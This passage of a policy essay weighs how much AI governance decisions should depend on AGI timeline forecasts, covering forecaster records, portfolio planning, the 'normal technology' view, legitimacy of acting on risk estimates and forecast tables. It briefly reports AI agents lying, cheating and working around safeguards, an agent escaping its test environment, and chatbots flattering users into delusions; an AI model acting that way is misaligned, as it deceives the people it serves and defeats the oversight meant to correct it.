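Some forecasters may also have better records than others, in which case they deserve more weight. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the previous 18 months, people would have done quite well by taking what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it within six to 18 months. Most other groups had expected too little progress.

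If three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 80%, 40% and 15%, their equally weighted average is 45%. If their records justify weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the average rises to about 60%, and the hurdle for Ord's book rises from about 1.8 to 2.5. A good record over 18 months is weak evidence about events decades away, so the weights shouldn't become too lopsided. Even with an average of 60%, there is a 40% chance that transformative AI will take more than five years to arrive.

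### Too little for every date

A planner who accepts the wide range might still object that spreading effort across it leaves too little for any one date. Many projects need a minimum amount of money or staff to achieve anything. For example, a foundation with $30 million might want to fund three programmes, to prepare for AGI in two, ten and twenty-five years. If each needs $20 million to work, giving each $10 million would make all three fail.

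Ord argues that people should specialise. A government, or the AI safety community as a whole, should make sure somebody is working on each period in which AGI might plausibly arrive, but no individual has to cover them all. A lobbyist with good contacts in the present administration should use them now. A young official who could be running a ministry in ten years shouldn't abandon that career because AGI might come first. In his view, people can safely choose one period to work on, as long as they don't treat it as certain and don't all choose the same one.

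For the foundation, this means funding one programme properly and checking that others are funding the rest. A government can do the checking within its own budget. Nobody is in charge of dividing the work across the AI safety community, and Ord himself is unsure what its members are working on, which shows how hard it is to see which dates they have neglected.

Another approach is to choose a single measure that suits every date. *Enough about AI timelines* recommends a "timeline-robust intervention", such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, because the demand makes sense at almost any level of AI capability. This avoids splitting the budget, but a pause helps only if the campaign succeeds before dangerous AI exists. A campaign that needed until 2035 to win over the public would be too late if AGI arrived in 2029.

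Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without any slowdown. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way, so he considers it a mistake to treat superintelligence in 2027 as either impossible or the expected case. He therefore judges a plan bad if it assumes more time than there may be, or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

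A national strategy made up entirely of eight-year training programmes would not help if AGI arrived within two years, and one that spent its whole budget on emergency measures for 2027 would have nothing left if AGI arrived later. A strategy should cover both cases, as a town at risk of flooding does when it has an evacuation plan ready while it is still building its earthworks. Individual projects don't have to cover both if the portfolio as a whole does. A doctorate on AI safety would finish too late to help if AGI arrived soon, but that is no reason to stop the student as long as someone else is working on the next two years.

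A plan can pass the tests and still be bad. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, so he wants more time. If companies or governments agree to slow down, AGI will arrive later than the forecasts suggest, and projects that take years will be worth more. A government that had cancelled its long-term safety research to campaign for a pause would then have gained the time the research needed, but would have to restart it from nothing.

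## The case that the next few years of progress matter whatever the date of AGI

People who disagreed about when AGI would arrive used to disagree about whether to prepare for it too, but Helen Toner's *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) argues that they no longer have to. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetime, perhaps in 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because the work might take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement. The claim that human-level AI might arrive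 before 2050 was bold then, and she cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

By 2025, many people who called their timelines to AGI long meant 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. Suppose a country needs 12 years to negotiate a treaty, develop ways to check compliance and train inspectors. It can wait 18 years before starting if AGI is 30 years away, but only three if AGI is 15 years away.

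A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had shortened only among people she knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied "not in our lifetimes". Their laughter is weak evidence about AI. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But the reader was right that Toner's argument works only on people who expect AGI within about 20 years. A minister who agrees with the physicists needs a reason to act that doesn't depend on AGI.

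### Four premises

The wider argument offers such a reason:

1. AI can have serious effects while falling far short of AGI.
2. Some of these effects can arrive within one to three years.
3. What people decide in those years shapes what they can do later.
4. Many useful measures are the same whether AGI comes early or late.

If all four are true, people should act on the next few years of progress without first agreeing on a date for AGI.

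If AI short of AGI had no serious effects, the only reason to act now would be to prepare for AGI, and its date would matter a great deal. What AI can do without being AGI is a question of fact. In 2026, for example, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Whether an effect is serious depends partly on values, so two officials can agree on how many clerks AI will replace and still disagree about whether the state owes those clerks anything.

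The claim that effects can arrive within one to three years is factual, and people who expect AGI late can accept it. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. Yet Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those skills are not serious effects in themselves, and firms might take a decade to make much use of them. In that case, governments could watch the effects develop before responding, and the argument would lose its urgency.

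*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from RAND, an American policy research organisation, based on the idea that early decisions shape later ones. Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, RAND wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy includes technology for verifying agreements, regulators with the expertise to govern AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A president who wanted to sign a treaty in 2031 could not rely on it if nobody had built a way to check compliance.

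How hard early decisions are to reverse is a factual question, but how much today's taxpayers should pay to give a future government more choices is a question of values. Even if governments could easily reverse their early decisions, protection against cyberattacks would be worth buying for its own sake, though someone who worried only about AGI would have less reason to care about it.

Whether early and late AGI dates call for the same measures is mainly a factual question, although people need values to decide which measures are useful. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that the right actions differ greatly between AGI in one year and AGI in 100 years, but not much across more reasonable ranges. His list of actions to take whatever the date of AGI included better risk assessment, more coordination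 between AI developers, basic safety research, and getting competent people into governments and companies.

A joint article by forecasters with very different expectations supports Brundage. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual economic growth. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the two groups of forecasters still agree that developers should be transparent, independent auditors should check developers' work, and governments should be able to track AI progress. They also want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself unmonitored.

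Broad agreement of this kind can hide large differences. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two things humanity needs if it is to benefit from AI: arrangements that let people live alongside AI and keep real control over their lives, and enough global security to build those arrangements. Two governments could accept both needs and still differ a hundredfold in what they spent on them. If no spending served both AI's near-term effects and preparation for AGI, every dollar for the first would be a dollar less for the second, and a government would need a date for AGI to divide its budget.

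### A weak version and a strong version

People can conclude from these premises that near-term gains justify some action by themselves. They can also draw the stronger conclusion that these gains matter more to a planner than the date of AGI does.

The best argument for the weak version is that many decisions don't require an AGI forecast. Suppose a health ministry can secure its hospitals' computers for $50 million. It estimates that, without this work, there is a 60% chance that AI-assisted attacks will do $200 million of damage in the next two years, and it expects the new security to prevent all of that damage. The expected benefit is $120 million, more than twice the cost. The minister should approve the spending whether she thinks AGI is impossible or expects it in 2029.

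Even people who dismiss superintelligence can therefore accept the weak version. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. He thinks building them would take many key technical innovations, not just larger language models. He regards the idea that AI will produce these innovations by improving itself as an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists. But he still thinks companies can do harm by trying to build superintelligence, which gives him a reason to want action now.

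But the weak version justifies only measures that are worthwhile for their near-term effects alone. It would support securing the hospitals, but not a research programme on controlling AI that is far more capable than people. It also doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on each.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes a stronger version of the case in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He suspects that this is the wrong way to frame the subject.

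The best argument for his suspicion is that particular capabilities, rather than AGI, set many of the deadlines. In another 2025 post in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Toner recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming cheap and widely available. Suppose a leading model can first run a serious cyberattack unaided in June 2027, and 18 months later criminals can get a cheap model that does the same. Defenders then have until December 2028 to prepare, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

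Brundage's experience at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. He and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at language and at generating images between 2020 and 2022, but he recalls that this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to examine each system when it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and alert those who had ignored the earlier forecasts. A vague forecast of AGI might help even less than this accurate two-year forecast of specific capabilities did.

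Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who doubt that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks their best arguments are about speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, and change the world more gradually, than people with short timelines expect, but they don't show that it is heading in a different direction. A government that waits for the two sides to agree on the speed will overlook their agreement about the direction.

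The strong version fails, however, for measures meant to gain time and for measures that take a long time. Patel reports, for example, that Christiano's call to pause algorithmic progress rests on his estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. Someone who put that chance at 1 in 1,000 would have much less reason to pause the research now.

Kokotajlo's team has proposed a longer slowdown. In their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the power it brings. The deal delays superintelligence by 12 years if it would otherwise have arrived in 2028, but by only two if it would otherwise have arrived in 2038, and the two countries may have had to make most of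 the same concessions for the shorter delay.

Long research programmes, by contrast, are worth more if AGI comes late. Toby Ord gave Wiblin an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to have fewer nuclear-capable bombers, but each needed proof that the other had reduced its fleet. Eventually somebody suggested cutting the bombers in half with a circular saw so that the other side's spy planes could see the result. Ord says people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for a long time. A ten-year programme to find equally good ways of verifying an AI treaty could be very valuable if AGI arrives in 2045, but it will be less than half finished if AGI arrives in 2030.

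The strong version is therefore true of only some measures. A hospital that needs protection from the next generation of cyberattacks can largely ignore the date of AGI, but a diplomat deciding whether to seek a ten-year slowdown has to take it into account.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about when AGI will arrive. Dwarkesh Patel expected a debate when they met on his podcast in November 2026, but they agreed on much more than he had anticipated.

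Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at 10 to 20%. They disagreed mainly over whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without more chips or much new real-world data. If it could, the feedback might produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

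Both men still concluded that society has to face how much AI might change the world and needs a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty to make superintelligence go well.

The rule from the opening section, that a measure is worth taking if *p* × *B* > *C*, shows when they should agree. Dividing both sides by *p* × *C* gives

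*B* / *C* > 1 / *p*

If the probability of the explosion is 50%, a worthwhile measure has to prevent harm worth more than twice its cost if the explosion happens. At 20% it has to prevent more than five times its cost, and at 10% more than ten times. The table assumes that a measure does nothing useful if there is no explosion before 2029.

| Harm prevented if the explosion happens | Worth it at 50% (Kokotajlo)? | Worth it at 20% (Erdil's higher figure)? | Worth it at 10% (Erdil's lower figure)? |
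|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | No | No | No |
| 3 times the cost | Yes | No | No |
| 7 times the cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 times the cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A serious plan requires little sacrifice compared with what is at stake, so it probably belongs in the bottom row for both men. A pause requires far more, and they disagree about it because Erdil thinks it is too early. Their different probabilities may explain only part of this disagreement. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they greatly outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Someone who expects powerful AI to be kind will expect a pause to prevent less harm, and so will have less reason to want one even if an explosion is certain.

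They may also agree less about China in practice. If stopping the antagonism meant dropping chip export controls, the date of AGI would matter again, because the case for those controls is strongest if AGI comes early.

The conversation supports the claim that many useful measures are the same for different dates, but only across part of the range. Erdil's median is late, but he gives a 10 to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is high enough to justify a great deal of preparation. Newport, who thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, would presumably put the chance close to zero. If it were 0.1%, a measure aimed only at superintelligence would have to prevent damage worth more than 1,000 times its cost. Newport and Kokotajlo could still agree on protecting hospitals, because that is worthwhile even without an intelligence explosion.

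### Whether the debate about dates is worth its cost

If so many measures suit both Kokotajlo and Erdil, people may be spending too much time arguing about dates. Brundage estimated in 2022 that capable people had spent at least dozens of person-years on AGI timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He thought the work had been useful at first, because it showed that AGI this century was a serious possibility, but that further precision would persuade few of the remaining doubters. In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases in which more confidence about timelines would have helped much.

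One campaigner for a pause argues that the debate over when AGI will arrive gets far more attention than it deserves. In the campaigner's view, forecasts frighten newcomers without telling them what to do. Forecasts also lead people to drop good projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which often turn out to be worse.

One objection is that career and budget decisions still depend on the date. One safety researcher explained that with five years left, it would make sense to scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With ten years, it would make sense to look for new ideas that others could scale up later, and with 20, to train more researchers and clarify the problems. The proportional difference in the time left matters more here than the number of years, so moving from five years to ten changes the plan, but moving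 from 20 to 25 barely does.

How much to spend also depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. In the replies to Brundage's post, one reader pointed out that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years can justify spending twice as much on the same result. Another noted that if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its value. Brundage accepted that some very expensive choices, such as funding a preferred AI company or buying computing power, could depend more on timelines than the policies he had in mind.

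The date of AGI may also affect which problem a person should work on. A commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because the world will have changed less by the time AGI arrives, so it is easier to design measures that fit. The commenter also thinks AGI would be more dangerous if it came early, so successful work would prevent more harm.

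Brundage later changed his mind about part of his argument. He came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, so if AI is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. Before COVID, governments received many warnings about pandemics and did too little. A forecast can therefore help get the best measures adopted, even when it doesn't affect which ones are best.

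For someone already willing to act, a better forecast is useful only if it could change their decision. Suppose a foundation can fund a quick project worth 1 unit, or a ten-year project worth 3 units if it finishes before AGI and nothing otherwise. The ten-year project is better as long as the chance of AGI within ten years is below two thirds. Research that moves the foundation's estimate from 30% to 50% would not change its choice, but a smaller move from 60% to 70% would favor the quick project.

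## The case against steering by AGI forecasts

The remaining position is to leave AGI forecasts out of policy and govern AI by what it does once people use it. Some supporters think no particular day will mark AGI's arrival. Others object to coercing people based on guesses about catastrophe, or think that talk of AGI mainly helps the companies building it. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

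### A milestone nobody could see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They have since contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb immediately affected the war. They expect that AGI won't be easy to recognize or have such immediate effects. Disputes over whether existing models already count as AGI support their view that it will be hard to recognize.

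Defining AGI by its effects, as OpenAI does, doesn't solve the problem. An AI's ability to outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which a laboratory test can't determine. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, so a minister would have no basis for acting on a company's announcement that it had built AGI.

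They expect AI to change the world through a chain of steps, each with its own speed limit:

1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as a better language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: people and firms decide to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

A review on the legal website Jotwell illustrates the chain with a new model, a legal research tool built on it, and widespread use of the tool by law firms. A company might train the model in months. The tool then has to be reliable enough for lawyers to rely on it in a case, and firms have to rethink how they check work, train junior staff and bill clients.

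Factories took decades to benefit from electricity for similar reasons. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk show the same gap between adoption and benefit in the early use of generative AI. About 40% of American adults were using it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Making those hours a quarter more productive would raise overall labour productivity by less than 1%. Many more people use AI now, but the number of users is still a poor guide to how much work has changed.

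Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this view with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that governments can worry less about how fast AI capabilities improve and more about how people use them. People mostly feel the benefits and harms of AI when somebody deploys it, so society has many chances to intervene after a model exists. For example, a model that could run a bank's payments has no power over them until the bank connects it.

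The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) favours a policy of "resilience", which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail. The alternative it most often criticises is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. The paper argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If thieves copy a model's weights, nonproliferation has failed for that model, but a hospital that has repaired its software and kept offline backups still has some protection, no matter who holds the model or when an attack comes.

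### "Normal" does not mean small

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared the scale of AI to that of the Industrial Revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." The journalist Derek Thompson lists what the two consider normal for a major technology: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or control, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulators catch up, as in coal mining and meatpacking. By "normal" they do not mean that governments can relax.

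AI's social effects can be hard to predict even when its technical progress is forecast well. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say it mostly got the social effects wrong, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which by 2025 had not happened on the scale they feared. Few foresaw that chatbots would flatter some users into delusions. An official with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities might therefore still have prepared for the wrong harm.

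This is a better argument for resilience than slow diffusion is, because it holds even if AI improves and spreads quickly. But it makes resilience harder to plan, since officials must choose which defences to fund without knowing what the harms will be.

### The forecast that remains

The argument from diffusion still relies on a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for faster adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. More importantly, an AI as adaptable as a person might fit itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electricity, so their experience may be a poor guide to how quickly such an AI would spread.

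The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he accepts that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

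A government that follows the framework is therefore betting that no such break will come before it can change course. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what its authors see as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. There could still be a large chance of something much worse, and a government has to plan for that too.

Individuals face the same difficulty. Narayanan told his audience that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years may try to get rich first, while people who expect it to amplify their abilities should build skills. He recommends building skills, and thinks those who don't may waste the best opportunity in history to do so. His advice also depends on a forecast, and it is good advice if he is right about the next few years.

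Slow diffusion also gives less protection against dangers that arise before a product reaches the public. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company can lose control of one during testing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that they paid too little attention to risks during development and relied too much on companies to take basic precautions. They now call for urgent action and clear legal liability. Speed matters more for these risks because society gets fewer chances to intervene.

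Williams knows of no conclusive argument against imminent superintelligence. He thinks that sceptics must therefore admit they could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### What a government may do on a guess

A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that liberal democracies should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government tries to prevent a catastrophe by banning companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download. A start-up that depends on such models is harmed immediately, though its founders may not believe the catastrophe will happen. They can fairly ask how its probability was estimated.

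Forecasters could support their estimates with past cases or a reliable theory. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and human extinction caused by AI has no good one. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI research and politics might lead to extinction.

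That leaves personal judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
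|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

These differences could easily decide a policy. Suppose a restriction would cost $50 billion and prevent a catastrophe whose harm a government values at $10 trillion. At the experts' median of 3%, the expected benefit is $300 billion, six times the cost. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, it is $38 billion, less than the cost. An official who relied on the experts' estimate would have to explain to the start-up why the superforecasters' estimate was wrong.

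The official can't simply trust whoever has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to a one-in-a-million disaster. Her forecasts are wrong for only about 1% of events, and each error barely affects her score, so the difference between their average scores is tiny compared with the effect of luck. It would take about a hundred million predictions to be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead under a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

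All this concerns the probability of extinction, not the date of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. But they object that the milestones in AGI forecasts are often too easy or too vague. When they wrote, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The legitimacy argument therefore still allows a ministry to use a well-defined forecast of when AI will automate a particular kind of work.

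One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make things worse. They reply that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. But a company that builds a dangerous system may impose a risk on people who reasonably object to it, and those people can ask the government for an explanation too. The burden of proof should depend on what the government proposes, so banning a technology needs a stronger justification than requiring its makers to report accidents.

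In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) offers a way to express uncertainty without relying on one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Extrapolating from those sides gives a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one if the three unseen sides all do. Lohn calls the first fraction, one sixth, "belief" and the second, four sixths, "plausibility". The gap between them measures your ignorance.

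Two experts can both say that catastrophe has a 25% probability and mean very different things. One may be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, while the other may have almost no evidence either way. Lohn wants officials to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. If the second expert is right, catastrophe is plausible because almost no evidence rules it out, but little evidence supports it either. That might justify funding research and emergency plans but make a ban harder to defend.

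### Cotra and the slow growth of consensus

Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) she has more sympathy for the legitimacy argument than most people who share her fears. She compares science to a court. A court ignores rumours about a defendant even when they are good evidence, because a system that admitted them would convict too many innocent people. Science has similarly strict rules about what counts as established. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed these rules, the result would more often be harmful policies such as vaccine bans than thoughtful regulation of AI.

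Waiting for a scientific consensus can delay action for decades. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. Something like a consensus formed about eighty years later, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990. If a consensus on AI took eighty years from now, it would arrive early in the next century, long after most forecasters expect AGI. Cotra thinks science's conservative norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed".

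AI also changes while scientists are studying it. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because some programmers dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on, to avoid the risk of having to do their normal work without AI.

The Arrhenius example is persuasive partly because he turned out to be right. A government in 1896 would have had trouble telling his prediction from the many speculative ones scientists have made that turned out to be wrong. Cotra wants researchers to build a consensus faster, not governments to act on every plausible speculation. She thinks researchers have a real chance of agreeing on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. They already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating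 and working around safeguards, and each new model gives them more to study. But if consensus takes longer than she hopes, a government that waits for it before imposing anything costly will act too late.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

The diversion argument is about how forecasts affect politics, whether or not they are accurate. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will soon solve every other problem, almost any harm from building it looks acceptable. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AGI is therefore the best hope.

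AI Now thinks companies benefit from talk of AGI. The promise of AGI attracts investment in data centres, and the idea of a race to build it persuades governments to help companies instead of regulating them. Such talk also makes technical experts the authorities on fields they may know little about, so a nurse, for example, has less say over how her hospital uses AI. AI Now thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as promises of abundance, because both make today's flawed systems look all-powerful.

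Other critics add that the same people dominate both sides of the public debate. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how policymakers often defer to an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers, although AI experts are deeply divided. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety fears have "hijacked" the policy debate at least once a year since 2023.

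The worry about money has a precedent. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in AI and drew on fears of Japanese competition. AI Now calls it a universally acknowledged failure. But one failed programme is weak evidence about the AI of 2026, and a forecast can be both profitable and correct. Todd found that AI company leaders have recently been more accurate than most other forecasters. Officials can ask independent people to test company forecasts, as regulators do with a drug company's claims about its own drug. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, likewise suspect that the companies' warnings are self-serving but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

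In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) go further, calling the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They say that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They expect AI's energy demand to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. A recent United Nations report warned that the world could warm by 2.8°C by the end of the century. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, they see little reason to think that anyone will build it in time.

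Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI is weaker than their case about energy. They point out that nobody has a precise plan for building AGI, and ask why machines should be able to work out what people can't. But nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis either, until a mathematician working with Claude did so later that month. The proof shows that AI can help with problems that had defeated people for generations, though not that it can invent AGI. The article also moves from saying that imminent AGI is highly uncertain to calling the danger "minuscule". That doesn't follow, because if they are right that nobody can justify a number for this risk, nobody can justify calling it minuscule either.

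Data centres that burn gas emit carbon whether AGI is two years away or impossible, so a government can limit their emissions without taking a view on AGI.

People worried about AGI can reply that the same rules often address both AGI risks and present harms. Kapoor and colleagues found several such rules that the rival camps support. For example, a law that makes companies report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and an agent that escapes its test environment. One regulator could investigate both with largely the same powers. Concern about AGI can therefore bring extra support for a law that also reduces present harms.

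The reply is weaker where the two concerns compete. A government that believes it is racing China to AGI may speed up permits for gas-fired power stations that a government putting the climate first might refuse. Legislatures also have limited time, so a committee that spends its year on superintelligence may never get to the algorithm that wrongly denies people benefits. AI Now is most convincing when it can point to a specific decision that changed because officials expected AGI.

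### Preparing without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI as a basis for planning, but they do not reject preparation. In 2024 they wrote that governments should not ignore existential risk from AI. They wanted policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They have also supported early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement, although they doubt that it would transform the world as quickly as others fear.

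Critics of steering by AGI forecasts differ from people with short timelines mainly over exceptional powers. The education researcher Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the argument, quotes Kapoor's three objections to extraordinary government intervention: it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. All three could apply to an emergency order that stopped all AI training, but they would not apply to a budget for repairing hospital software.

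However, resilience also has to be built in time. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures, such as trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. Repairing a country's hospital software could take years, so a health ministry still needs a forecast of when criminals will have AI that can break into it.

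## How well the arrival of AGI can be dated

All four positions rely on forecasts, although some need only a forecast of what AI will be able to do in the next few years. In late 2026, forecasts of AGI's arrival still ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster gave 2047. Both groups expected AI to manage long software tasks much sooner.

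People who run AI laboratories tend to give earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

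| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The panel's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| The panel's experts | 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | Median 2030 |
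| The panel's superforecasters | The same | Median 2028 |
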